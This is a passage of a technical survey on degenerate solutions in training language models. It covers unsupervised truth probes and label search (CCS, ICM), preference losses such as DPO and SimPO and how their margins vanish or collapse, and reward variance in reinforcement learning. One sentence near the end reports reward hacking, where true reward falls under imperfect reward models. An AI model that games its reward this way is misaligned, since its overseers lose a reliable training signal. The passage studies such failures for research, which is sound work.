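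The confidence term reverses this. Schouten and Bloem's version squares the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives totals of 0.037 and 0.228. The term favours directions with large projections, which for a unit-length θ are the directions in which the data vary most. To check this, Schouten and Bloem measured how much of each learned θ lay in the first few principal components, the directions of greatest variance. On the film reviews, probes trained on consistency alone had almost nothing there, while probes trained on confidence alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first component (1 would mean the same direction).

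They conclude that the quantity to minimise is the variation of the sums *relative to* the variation of the activations. One way to write this is as a ratio,

Σ(θ · x⁺ + θ · x⁻)² / Σ[(θ · x⁺)² + (θ · x⁻)²],

summed over all pairs. It is 0 if the projections in every pair are exactly opposite and 2 if they are identical. In the example it is 0.2 for the good direction and 2 for the useless one. Doubling θ doesn't change it, so there is nothing to gain from a shorter probe. The other way is to subtract the denominator from the numerator, which leaves

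2 Σ(θ · x⁺)(θ · x⁻).

When θ has unit length, this is strongly negative only if the two projections are large and have opposite signs. A direction in the null space scores zero, so any direction that separates the pairs scores better.

Both versions are eigenproblems. The best θ is an eigenvector, a direction that a certain matrix only stretches or flips, and standard software computes it exactly, without gradient descent or a random starting point. The two versions matched CCS almost exactly where CCS was reliable, and their accuracy generally fell between its worst and best runs where it was not. On one dataset, with the activations taken at the full stop that ends each statement, CCS accuracy ranged from 48% to 94% depending on the starting point, while the eigenproblems gave 89% and 90%.

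The eigenvalues also help explain the failures. If the pairs differ in only one respect, a single eigenvalue should stand out, as one did for the Amazon reviews. In COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, two stood out. The first eigenvector tracked whether an answer was pleasant. After "The host served dinner to his guests", the answer that the guests went hungry scored 3.2 and the answer that they were gracious scored −2.3. The second eigenvector picked the plausible answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS run (68%), whereas the first did little better than guessing. Measuring consistency relatively therefore prevents the empty solution, but it cannot determine which of several consistent features is truth, so someone still has to look at examples or labels.

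### The cost of favouring prominent features

The main criticism of CCS was that features other than truth can also minimize its loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the feature and 0 otherwise, and let the probe output h(q) for the "Yes" text and 1 − h(q) for the "No" text. The outputs sum to one and one of them is always zero, so the consistency and confidence losses are both zero for any h. The proof concerns unrestricted probes and does not show that training finds a particular feature in real activations.

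Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues showed that CCS can learn features other than truth. They appended either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and trained CCS on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews fell to chance, and many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, detected the inserted word perfectly. When the prompt instead gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. CCS also agreed closely with principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variance and ignores consistency. This fits the later finding that the confidence term steers the probe toward such directions.

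Newer models and more realistic data have not removed the problem. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a distracting feature to a randomly chosen solution in each pair. When the feature was a character agreeing with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Accuracy thus fell more when the feature was probably more prominent. Methods without a confidence term, such as prompting the model with its own earlier labels, were also affected, so a better loss for CCS would not be enough.

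Their tests on unbalanced data show another way the signal can disappear. If every solution in the training set is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false. Subtracting the two averages then removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words. In the extreme case, truth no longer varies in the data, and its direction becomes one of the null directions. CCS did perform much worse when all the training solutions were correct. The same argument should apply when all of them are wrong, but in that case CCS surprisingly did as well as on balanced data, or better.

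A probe with zero weight is easy to spot because all its outputs are 0.5. But a probe that detects political leaning instead of factual accuracy still gives confident, consistent answers, and Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed when people have no labels to check against.

### When every example gets the same label

Other unsupervised methods search for labels directly, without a probe. Their degenerate solution assigns every example the same label, so the variation between labels shrinks to zero.

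Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced, looks for labels that a language model can predict from one another. Its score for a set of labels is

U = αP − I,

where P adds up the log-probability of each label given all the other labelled examples, I counts the contradictions, and α sets the balance. If every label is "true", a model that sees the others in its prompt will predict "true" for the next one with great confidence. P is then close to its maximum of zero, although the labels carry no information.

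Suppose there are 100 examples that form 50 contradictory pairs. If the model can infer each correct label with probability 0.9, P is 100 log 0.9, or −10.5. If it can infer each label in the uniform set with probability 0.99, P is −1.0. With α = 50, the value that Wen and colleagues start from, the uniform set scores about 477 points higher before contradictions are subtracted. The formula counts each of its 50 contradictions twice, once in each order, which subtracts only 100 points, so the uniform set would still be the optimum.

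Wen and colleagues indeed found that maximising U left many contradictions in place, and they added a repair step. The search runs as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model considers most probable in light of the others.
3. For each contradictory pair, try every consistent combination of labels and choose the one with the highest score.
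4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it with a probability that shrinks with the size of the drop and as the search goes on.

The logical rule determines which uniform labellings this excludes. For pairs of chatbot answers from the Alpaca dataset, "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A". Wen and colleagues' worked example takes this to mean that exactly one of the two is true, which excludes labelling everything true or everything false. For mathematics problems and for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the rule is that two different answers cannot both be true. This excludes labelling everything true but still allows labelling everything false.

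When the ablation removed logical consistency, results on TruthfulQA became only moderately worse because the search rarely ended in a uniform labelling, but on Alpaca it almost always did. A likely reason is that the correct labels are much easier to predict on TruthfulQA, where models trained on ICM's labels reach 90.9% accuracy, than on Alpaca, where they reach 68.0%. Uniform labels would then have less of an advantage on TruthfulQA. Across all tasks, Wen and colleagues report that removing the constraint often left the best runs as good as before but made results more variable. The constraint therefore mainly prevents collapse, and predictability supplies most of the information, whereas in CCS the supposed safeguard supplied most of it.

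With the constraint in place, ICM did far better than CCS on the same tasks: 77.0% against 67.0% on mathematics, 90.9% against 63.0% on TruthfulQA, and 68.0% against 53.0% on Alpaca. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) later reported that examples with ICM's labels helped a model predict survey answers as well as examples with the real labels did. On questions about global opinion, the model scored 71.7% with ICM's labels and 71.2% with the real ones. Labels that were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent did worse.

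ICM still depends on concepts that are prominent in the model. It did no better than guessing when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It shows that ICM and several related methods maximise, exactly or approximately, the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, which means finding the behaviour with the shortest description under the pretrained model. This objective counts against an arbitrary taste in poems, which takes extra words to describe. It also favours giving every example the same label, which takes almost no words to describe, unless something rules that out.

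### Two degenerate labellings of reasoning steps

A process reward model judges each step of a solution instead of only its final answer. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train one without labels. A candidate label for a solution is the position of the first wrong step, or "no error". They insert the corresponding plus and minus signs after the steps, feed the text to a language model, and add up the log-probabilities it assigns to the signs. To get better judgements, they put a batch of about 13 solutions into one text, so that the labels of earlier solutions act as examples for later ones.

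This brings back the problem that ICM had. In preliminary experiments, the joint score favoured two degenerate labellings, one that put the error at the first step of every solution and one that found no error anywhere. Gadetsky and colleagues call these the corner labels and subtract a penalty when there are too many of them. A solution with T steps gets the weight W = 1 + log √(T + 1). If S is the total weight of the solutions with a corner label and S_max the total weight of all solutions, the score of a batch of N solutions changes by

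−(1/N) max(0, S − (1 − ρ)S_max),

with ρ = 0.25. For solutions of equal length, nothing happens until more than 75% of them have a corner label.

The safeguard is deliberately weak. With six steps per solution, W is about 1.97, so a fully collapsed batch incurs a penalty of W/4, or 0.49, per solution. If the model predicts the uniform signs almost perfectly, an informative labelling will score higher than the collapsed one only if the geometric mean of the joint probabilities the model gives its signs for each solution exceeds e^(−0.49), or about 61%. The penalty would also apply to the correct labelling of a batch in which more than three quarters of the solutions contain no error.

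In an ablation, Gadetsky and colleagues varied ρ and found no significant difference in performance or in the entropy of the trained model's predictions, so its exact value seems to matter little. They describe no run without the term, so the evidence that it is needed comes from the preliminary experiments.

The trained model had not collapsed. The main score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in mathematical solutions, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. Either degenerate labelling would score zero because it gets every solution in one group wrong. The unsupervised model scored 58.3 on the easiest set of problems and 39.8 on the hardest, compared with 49.8 and 26.6 for the same language model judging one solution at a time.

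A separate entropy bonus, with strength γ, keeps the model from settling on one position per solution too early. Gadetsky and colleagues varied γ. At γ = 9 the predictions stayed nearly uniform over all positions, and at γ = 1 their entropy dropped almost to zero by step 400 of 1,000. They chose γ = 3 by checking the training curves for signs of collapse. Choosing the value with the highest score would have selected γ = 1, where the entropy had collapsed.

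## Preference training and vanishing margins

Developers who train chatbots usually have labels in the form of comparisons. A person picks the better of two answers to a prompt, and a model learns from many such pairs. The standard losses, like the maximum entropy method, turn a difference in score into a predicted probability of the choice. This mostly avoids the degeneracy of inverse reinforcement learning, where a constant reward satisfies every constraint, even though each label gives only the order of two answers.

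### The Bradley–Terry and DPO losses

A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single score, r. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives its usual loss from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is i's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as *e* raised to a score turns this probability into σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), with the same function σ as in the truth probes. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of

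−log σ(r_w − r_l),

where r_w is the score of the chosen answer and r_l that of the rejected one. Their difference is the margin, Δ.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It takes β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the score of an answer y, where π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it was before this training, and β is a positive constant. The loss becomes

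−log σ(β[log π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) − log π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]).

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out that the policy and the reference are the same model at the first step of DPO, so every pair has a margin of zero. Training therefore starts at the collapsed solution, and the important question is whether it moves the margins away from zero.

### When the best margin is zero

For a single pair, this loss has the same form as the maximum entropy likelihood for two actions. If everyone prefers the same answer, a margin Δ of zero is therefore not an optimum, because the loss there is log 2, about 0.69, and any positive margin lowers it. The slope, σ(Δ) − 1, is −½ at zero and never steeper than −1, so the gradient at zero is at least half as strong as at any other margin.

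Now suppose that only a fraction p of raters prefer the first answer. The average loss is

−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ).

Its slope is σ(Δ) − p, so the minimum lies at Δ = log(p/(1 − p)).

| p | Best margin | Loss at the best margin | Slope at zero margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.673 | −0.1 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.325 | −0.4 |

A margin of zero minimizes the loss only when raters split evenly. It is nearly optimal for a 60–40 split, where the best margin lowers the loss by only 3% compared with zero. An even split can come from strong but opposing preferences, for example if half the raters always want short answers and the other half always want long ones.

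Heavy regularisation can also shrink a margin. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, split the DPO loss into a part that rewards preferred answers and a regulariser that is smallest when all margins are zero. Suppose we multiply the regulariser by α. If only two answers are possible, their condition for the optimum reduces to

σ(Δ) = ½ + (p − ½)/α.

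Ordinary DPO has α = 1. With p = 0.9, raising α to 10 cuts the best margin from 2.20 to 0.16. The model still ranks the two answers correctly, but scores that differ so little give later reinforcement learning a weak signal.

### Near-identical answers

The signal can also disappear when raters agree, if the two answers look alike to the model. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, worked out the size of a reward model's update. For the final scoring layer it is exactly

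(1 − σ(Δ)) · ‖h_w − h_l‖,

where h_w and h_l are the model's internal states for the two answers, and a similar product bounds the update to the rest of the network. The first factor measures how wrong the ranking is. The second is small for, say, a correct program and a copy with one logical error. At zero margin, a pair whose states are 10 apart gives an update of 5, and a pair 0.1 apart gives 0.05, although the model is equally wrong about both. This is a lost signal, and a perfectly consistent set of labels does not prevent it.

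Xie and colleagues found this pattern in RewardBench, a test set for reward models, where the reasoning pairs had the closest internal states and the weakest gradients. Their remedy divides each pair's loss by the distance between its states and multiplies it by a running average of such distances. After training on 80,000 pairs, accuracy on reasoning rose from 75.4% to 80.7% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 71.7% to 76.9% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Overall accuracy rose by 1.3 and 1.7 points. Without the running average, the Gemma model's overall accuracy was 67.8%, below the 72.3% it reached with the ordinary loss.

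Adding a required margin to the loss did not help here and lowered overall accuracy by about a point in both models. A required margin changes only the first factor in the update, which is ½ at zero margin and cannot exceed 1, so it can at most double an update that may be a hundred times too small.

DPO has a similar weakness. *TAB-PO* (2026) shows that when two answers begin with the same tokens, the gradients of those tokens cancel exactly, so only the tokens from the first difference onward contribute to training. If the answers are long structured records that differ in one field, most of those tokens may be unrelated to the field that decided the preference.

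Researchers disagree about what to do with small-margin pairs. A margin near zero does not show whether the label is wrong or the model has yet to learn the difference. Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, treat such pairs as likely noise. They remove pairs that the model ranks wrongly if training on the full dataset makes the margin worse, and then thin out the pairs whose margins stay near zero. (Their printed formula for the thinning favours small margins, which must be a sign error.) *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues for keeping difficult pairs and changing how the model trains on them. Xie and colleagues' reasoning results support keeping them, at least in carefully labelled data.

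### Models that judge their own answers

In self-rewarding training, a model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them itself, and trains with DPO on its best and worst answers. The next round repeats this with the improved model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, measured the pairs that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model produced over four rounds. The score gap between chosen and rejected answers, scored by GPT-4o-mini rather than the model itself, shrank ninefold, and the model's internal states for the two became more alike. Wang and colleagues prove that the DPO gradient is at most proportional to the distance between those states, so it vanishes if they coincide.

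Here the chosen and rejected answers in the training data become too similar, because the model's worst answers improve along with its best. Wang and colleagues therefore take the rejected answer from the original model whenever its worst answer scores lower than the current model's worst. They also train a temporary next version of the model and use its best answer as the chosen one if it scores higher. With the same computing budget, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot test judged by a model, rose from 19.7% to 29.4%. Changing only the rejected answers gave 29.1%, nearly all of the gain.

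The win rate of ordinary self-rewarding kept rising in Wang and colleagues' results, from 11.0% after the first round to 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% in later rounds, although they describe the method as collapsing. The shrinking gap made training less effective but did not stop the improvement.

### Margin floors

The usual way to put a floor on a margin is to subtract a required amount m inside the loss, giving −log σ(Δ − m). At zero margin, this raises the gradient's magnitude with respect to Δ from ½ to σ(m), which is 0.95 for m = 3. *Llama 2* (2023) reports tests of such a term in a reward model, with m larger when annotators preferred the chosen answer more strongly. One version used 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four grades of preference, and the other used 3, 2, 1 and 0. The term improved accuracy on clearly different answers. The larger values improved it further but also pushed the scores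 toward two extremes.

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) does the same for DPO. The offset grows with the difference in quality between the two answers, and an offset of zero is ordinary DPO. In a summarisation test where human ratings set the offset, the method's summaries beat human-written ones more often, on average, than DPO's did.

*SimPO* (2024) drops the reference model, scores an answer by β times its average log-probability per token, and subtracts a fixed target γ. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead minimises

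(Δ′ − 1/(2τ))²,

where Δ′ is the DPO margin without the factor β and τ sets the strength of regularisation. This target is a floor and a ceiling at once, because overshooting costs as much as falling short. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains the reason for the ceiling: DPO may regularise too little and converge to a policy that always gives the same answer.

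These losses treat disagreement among raters differently. The table gives the best margin for each loss when a fraction p of raters prefer the first answer and the required margin or target is 1.

| Loss when the first answer wins | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log σ(Δ), no floor | 0 | 0.41 | 2.20 | no finite value |
| −log σ(Δ − 1), subtracted margin | 0 | 0.73 | 3.10 | no finite value |
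| max(0, 1 − Δ), hinge | anything from −1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |
| (Δ − 1)², fixed target as in IPO | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |

None of these floors forces a preference when raters split evenly on a pair. The hinge loss, one of the alternatives tried in *Skywork-Reward* (2024), gives a 60% majority the same margin as a 90% majority, so the margin no longer shows how much raters agree. The last column matters most in practice because many datasets have only one label per pair, which has the same effect on the loss as unanimous agreement. Training with either logistic loss then keeps widening the margin without limit.

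IPO measures the margin relative to the reference model, so a pair can still be in the wrong order when the loss is zero. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves this. If the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability 5 higher than the chosen one and the target margin is 2, the rejected answer is still ahead by 3 when the loss reaches zero.

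In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2026) note that SimPO's fixed target wastes updates on pairs that the model already ranks well. They set a larger target for pairs whose margin is below the current batch's average and none for the rest. Before a final rescaling, their target is proportional to that average, so it shrinks if all margins in the batch shrink together.

### What a margin leaves free

A minimum gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers still allows both to fall. Suppose that during training the chosen answer's log-probability goes from −50 to −60 and the rejected answer's from −55 to −85. The gap grows from 5 to 25. With β = 0.1 and the starting policy as the reference, the DPO margin rises from 0 to 2 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the chosen answer has become about 22,000 times less likely.

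Adding the same constant to both log-probabilities leaves the DPO loss unchanged, an underlying problem that Guo and colleagues call likelihood underdetermination. The result is usually called likelihood displacement, which *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes as DPO's tendency to take the probability of both answers to zero. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows both log-probabilities falling in Pythia-410M, a small language model, while the separation between the answers improves.

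Displacement is not always harmful. Any particular long answer has a tiny probability, and some of the probability it loses may go to other good answers. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) observes that DPO and SimPO improve a model's output despite causing displacement. Whether displacement does harm depends on where the probability goes, and the loss function has no term for this.

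### Why both answers fall together

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* attributes the joint movement of the two answers' probabilities to gradient entanglement. Two answers to the same prompt usually share much of their wording and content, so an update that makes one less likely tends to make the other less likely too.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, turn this into a test. Let s_w and s_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and let d_w and d_l be the weights that the loss puts on raising the chosen answer and lowering the rejected one. For very small steps, the log-probability of the chosen answer changes at the rate

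d_w‖s_w‖² − d_l(s_w · s_l),

and that of the rejected answer at the rate

d_w(s_w · s_l) − d_l‖s_l‖².

DPO always gives the chosen and rejected gradients equal weight (d_w = d_l). Suppose both weights are 1, the chosen gradient s_w has length 1, the rejected gradient s_l has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them, ρ, is 0.8. Then s_w · s_l = 1.6, so the log-probability of the chosen answer changes at a rate of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and that of the rejected answer at 1.6 − 4 = −2.4. The margin therefore grows at a rate of 1.8 while both answers become less likely.

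For the chosen answer's probability to hold steady or rise while the rejected answer's falls, the ratio d_w/d_l must lie between ρ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖ and ‖s_l‖/(ρ‖s_w‖). Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. In the example it runs from 1.6 to 2.5, so DPO's ratio of 1 is below it. The band narrows as the two gradients become more alike, and at ρ = 0.99 it runs only from 1.98 to 2.02. This is another reason near-identical pairs are difficult to train on.

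Their remedy, reward calibration, rescales the two gradients so that the ratio equals ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖, the centre of the band. This changes the rates in the example to about +0.28 and −0.57. The chosen answer gains probability, but the margin grows less than half as fast as before.

Calibration seems to protect against bad runs more than it improves training in general. On Mistral-7B, it raised DPO's average score over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. That overstates the usual benefit, because the uncalibrated run had largely failed. It scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, which is about what guessing would give. When the original run had worked, calibration had little effect. SimPO's average on Mistral-7B went from 36.36 to 36.37, and DPO's on Qwen2.5-7B went from 44.8 to 45.3.

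### Floors under the probabilities themselves

Several methods add a term for the absolute probability of an answer. One of them, DPO-Positive, subtracts

λ max(0, log π_ref(y_w)/π(y_w))

inside the brackets of the DPO loss, so the chosen answer costs something once it falls below its reference probability. In the example where it fell from −50 to −60, this term is 10λ. With β = 0.1 and λ = 5, it turns the margin of 2 into −3 and the loss of 0.13 into 3.05, far worse than at the start of training.

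Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, protect both answers. Their loss has three parts:

- An anchor, −λ_w log π(y_w), rewards a high probability for the chosen answer.
- A penalty on each token of the rejected answer, λ_l[log(1 + e^(−log π − δ))]^2.5, grows quickly once the token becomes unlikely.
- A margin term falls to exactly zero once the gap in average log-probability per token reaches 1.5, with a second, softer threshold at 1.0 that reduces the push before then.

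With their settings, λ_l = 0.1 and δ = 1.25, a rejected token with a probability of 29% adds about 0.04 to the penalty, and one at 0.005% adds about 22. The model can still learn to prefer the chosen answer, but it incurs a large penalty if it makes ordinary words and grammar extremely unlikely just because they occurred in a rejected answer.

Afanasyev and Iov trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. On Gemma3-4B, SLIME scored 6.15 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test, compared with 5.15 for DPO and 5.03 for SimPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, SLIME scored 13.1, DPO 11.8 and SimPO 0.7. With Llama3.2-3B, DPO scored higher than SLIME on Arena-Hard, 11.1 to 9.7. Removing SLIME's anchor lowered the Gemma model's MT-Bench score to 5.21, and removing the penalty on rejected tokens lowered it to 5.74.

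The evidence is therefore fairly good for the anchor but weaker for the floor under rejected tokens. Changing the exponent in the floor's penalty moved the score between 5.66 and 6.15 with no clear pattern, and each setting was run with only one random seed. SimPO may also have been at a disadvantage, since Afanasyev and Iov set γ to 0.2, while *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) gives 0.5 to 1.4 as typical.

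### A shared shift that ruins generation

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme result of training on relative scores in *ECHO*. They trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four answers about driving, ranked by the severity of their physical consequences. The loss compared average log-probabilities per token, as SimPO's does, but without a target margin. After 504 steps, the model put the best answer first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. When it generated text, however, 96% of its samples were degenerate, and almost all of these repeated the fragment "textt", which the original model hardly ever used. Fourteen of 17 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, collapsed in this way or into repeating forms of a single word within six times as much training.

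The cause is a shift in the final hidden state, the list of numbers from which a language model computes a score for every possible next token. Training moved this state by nearly the same vector at every position, in every prompt, and in both chosen and rejected answers. Li and colleagues added the shift to the original models and measured its effect in four collapsing runs. It lowered the log-probabilities of both answers by 15 to 65 per token but changed the margin by only 0.2 to 2.7, so a loss that depends on the margin provides almost no gradient to counter the shift. The shift also raises the scores of the same few tokens everywhere, and once one of them outscores the token that the original model would have picked, it can dominate the text.

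Further experiments showed that the shift causes the collapse. Adding it to an untrained copy of the model made the repeated token dominate on every held-out prompt, but adding random vectors of the same length did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect from a collapsed model's token scores lowered the share of degenerate samples on 60 prompts from 100% to zero.

Ordinary DPO also produces a shared shift, but a much smaller one. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each loss keeps widening the margin. They treat a logistic loss as having stopped once its gradient falls to about 1% of its size at zero margin, and convert that point into a gap in log-probability per token. The table shows their runs on Llama-2-7B with UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The win rate is the share of prompts on which an outside reward model preferred the trained model's answer to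 the original model's.

| Loss and amount of training | Gap at which the push stops | Degenerate samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 42 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 2.4 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all weights trained, three times as long | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, three times as long | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

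DPO is protected because it sums log-probabilities over the whole answer, which spreads the required margin over hundreds of tokens. Its reference model doesn't explain the protection, since adding one to the per-token loss changed little. SimPO's nominal target in these runs, γ/β, was a log-probability gap of only 0.4 per token, but its gradient fades only at a gap six times as large. A minimum margin can therefore contribute to the damage if the loss sets no maximum.

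In SimPO's first run, few samples were counted as degenerate but the win rate was very low, because the output had become strings of unrelated words, which a test for repetition does not catch. These runs started from models without instruction training. When Li and colleagues started from SimPO's own public checkpoint, which had instruction training, the win rate was 63%, but it fell to 34% with three times as much training.

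Ranking accuracy was misleading. Across 17 runs on UltraFeedback, the runs that ranked unseen answers most accurately tended to produce the text that two outside reward models scored lowest, with rank correlations of −0.78 and −0.79. The shift itself is an earlier warning sign. In seven of nine models with regular snapshots, the token that later took over was already among the eight that the shift favoured most, up to 1,200 steps beforehand.

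To prevent the collapse, Li and colleagues subtract the shared shift from the hidden states before computing the loss on rejected answers, so that aiming the shift at one token no longer lowers the loss. They also penalise the shift's length, its largest effects on token scores, or both. With these changes, none of four base models collapsed at training lengths that had previously made them collapse, and accuracy at ranking pairs stayed between 94% and 96%. The ranking task therefore did not require the collapse, so the collapse counts as an unnecessary drift to zero in the variety of the model's output.

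Putting a floor under the chosen answer's probability worked less well than controlling the shift on the main measure, the share of displaced probability that ends up on a single token. After Llama-2 was trained for three times the usual length, DPO-Positive, the regulariser from *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* and a plain anchor on the chosen answer all left 71% to 81% of the displaced probability on one rare token. With control of the shift, the largest share on any token was 20%, and that token was an ordinary one. But only 2% of samples were degenerate with the plain anchor, compared with 6% to 12% with control of the shift, so the plain anchor did at least as well when judged by the generated text.

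## Rewards that do not separate a model's answers

Reinforcement learning usually takes its reward from a model trained on preferences, with the Bradley–Terry loss, or from an automatic check of the answer. Either way, the policy learns only from differences in reward. Suppose it has two possible answers to a prompt and gives the first with probability p = σ(s), where s is an adjustable score. If the answers earn r₁ and r₂, the slope of the expected reward with respect to s is

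p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂).

The slope is zero if r₁ and r₂ are equal. It is also close to zero when p is near 0 or 1, because the policy then almost never gives one of the two answers. So even a reward function that perfectly separates good answers from bad ones can provide little or no training signal if the answers the policy is likely to give all receive about the same reward.

### Reward variance and training time

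In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure how far rewards separate a model's answers using reward variance, the average squared distance of an answer's reward from the policy's mean reward on that prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled answers. If the policy has only two possible answers, with probabilities p and 1 − p and rewards r₁ and r₂, the variance is p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)². At p = 0.5, rewards of 1 and 0 give a variance of 0.25, and rewards of 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.0025. Doubling every reward quadruples the variance, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

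Earlier work had shown that a low variance makes the gradient small, but a small gradient could in principle grow quickly once training starts. Razin and colleagues prove that it does not, because the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. If V is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start, the time until the expected reward rises by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

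V^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance a thousandfold therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound holds for both the reward used in training and the true reward it stands in for. Real training may slow down more, since this is only a lower bound, and the proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. In the other direction, *MMR1* (2025) proves that for REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, the expected improvement is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

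### Accurate reward models that teach badly

Developers mostly judge reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a model ranks correctly. Accuracy does not measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model that scores three answers 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in the right order is perfectly accurate on them, but such small differences give the policy very little signal to learn from.

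Razin and colleagues prove that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the true reward takes arbitrarily long to rise, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it rises quickly. The inaccurate model gives one good answer a much higher reward than all the others, which it may rank in reverse order. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy is at most 0.2%. Under this model, the true reward rises in a time at most inversely proportional to the starting policy's probability of giving the good answer. The proof covers policies that have a separate adjustable score for each answer, which are simpler than language models.

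They tested the idea on the language model Pythia-2.8B, using an existing reward model as the "true" reward. They trained five reward models, varying the share of training prompts whose answer pairs came from the policy. A sixth ranked answers in the same order as the true reward but gave them scores that were closer together.

| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
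|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training with one of the imperfect reward models even worked better than training on the true reward. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. These correlations are rough because they come from only six models, and the negative one is partly due to the squeezed model, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate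 and slow. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy matters more as training goes on. With the imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking. A second set of experiments used four public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies. The best reward model differed from policy to policy, which fits the theory, since the variance depends on the answers a policy gives. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise accordingly.

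### Groups in which every answer scores the same

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training on checked answers, samples a group of G answers to each prompt and gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token of the answer receives this advantage, so the update makes the whole answer more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the correct ones get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58.

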